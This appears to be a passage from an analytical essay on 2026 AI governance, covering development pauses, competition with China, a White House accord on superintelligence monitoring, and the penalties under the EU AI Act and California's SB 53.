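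The main difficulty is that Chinese companies could catch up. Amodei says that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies waited, and each 90-day wait set them back a full 90 days, two waits would use up a six-month lead and four would use up a year's. The actual setback would be smaller, because researchers could still use older models in the meantime. American companies could therefore wait a few times and stay ahead, but they could not keep doing so indefinitely.

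Fudan University, in Shanghai, describes a report that reaches a similar conclusion about pauses in general. A laboratory that stops while others advance falls behind without making the world much safer. The report therefore proposes that leading laboratories in several countries stop together, provided each can verify what the others do.

According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but has no plan for aligning the officials who would hold the power to stop it. Le Pogam also expects large companies to shape the rules in their own favour. His criticism is the earlier worry about world government on a smaller scale. A national regulator that can only delay or block dangerous models has much less power to abuse than a world government, though it could still favour the firms it knows best.

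OpenAI published its own proposal hours after Amodei's. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman suggested flexible limits on how far a superintelligence's abilities may exceed people's. OpenAI had also released figures on the *perplexity* of its models, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, and asked other developers to do the same. Outsiders could use regular perplexity figures to track how fast each company's pretraining was improving. The figures would not reflect gains from later stages of training, and somebody independent would have to run the tests.

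### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September President Trump and six executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

In the one-page accord, each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole arrangement. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. A company could keep every promise while using a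 lenient auditor, and the accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalized self-regulation. Amodei told reporters that it was only a start, whereas David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. The agreement's text acknowledges that lawmakers may later turn its measures into laws or regulations, so both men can claim it supports their view.

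Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the reporting channel. It could help either government avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, which would be useful even if both countries developed AI as fast as they could. The channel neither commits the countries to slow down nor lets them inspect each other's laboratories.

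### Rules with penalties

Binding rules existed before the accord. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and order a company to withdraw it from the market. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. Illinois has a law on AI audits, while the accord leaves audits to the companies' good faith.

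| Measure | Who has to comply | Who can check | What defection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February policy | Anthropic | Mostly Anthropic | Criticism |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | METR and Redwood, in part | Criticism |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic | Nobody outside the company | Criticism, and legal risk if the prospectus was false |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | The evaluators | Bad publicity, if the evaluators can speak freely |
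| White House accord | Six companies | Each company's own auditor | Criticism, and perhaps stricter laws later |
| US–China incident channel | Two governments | Neither can inspect the other | Mistrust |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is more |

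The July letter does not appear in the table because nobody could comply with it or break it.

For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, while a $1 million fine in California equals about ten minutes' revenue. A $1.5 billion fine could deter a company from ignoring its paperwork, but it might not deter one that expected to gain far more from a few months' lead. So the power to take a model off the European market probably matters more.

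Neither law limits how fast companies may develop AI. The European duties also apply mainly to models that companies put on the market, whereas recursive self-improvement happens inside a company, possibly with models it never releases. The rules with real penalties therefore do little to slow development, leaving that to measures that have no penalties.

### Whether competition erodes restraint or incidents strengthen it

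One interpretation of the year is that competition weakens restraint. Anthropic abandoned a firm promise in February because its rivals might not stop. OpenAI resumed training after 11 days, and Google released one model after another while Anthropic waited. Money adds to the pressure. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, and it warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that when Anthropic tries to lead so that it can set an example on safety, it encourages others to race toward superintelligence too.

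The other reading is that incidents teach people to accept more control. In July employees were asking the government to prepare for a slowdown. By the end of November the heads of two leading companies were proposing limits on their own technology, and Anthropic had delayed a model without waiting for a new incident. The accord also came quickly, less than three months after the July intrusions, while the test ban came nine years after Castle Bravo. This comparison is too favorable to the accord, however, because the accord, unlike the test ban, did not prohibit anything.

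Competition can sometimes spread caution too. Amodei says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become more interested in it. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is a plausible example, although public alarm gave him a separate reason to make it.

The two readings are compatible. Incidents seem to start the pauses, and competition probably limits how long they last. OpenAI stopped because something had gone wrong and restarted once it believed it had fixed the problem. A lasting slowdown would require companies to hold back even when they knew of no fault, and Anthropic's delay is the only clear case of that so far. Amodei now says that only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

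The evidence for either reading covers less than a year and mostly concerns two companies. Developers had just had a serious scare, and promises are easiest to make at such times. The nuclear treaties lasted for decades before they began to lapse, so a few months of restraint or backsliding are little evidence of what these companies would do over ten years.
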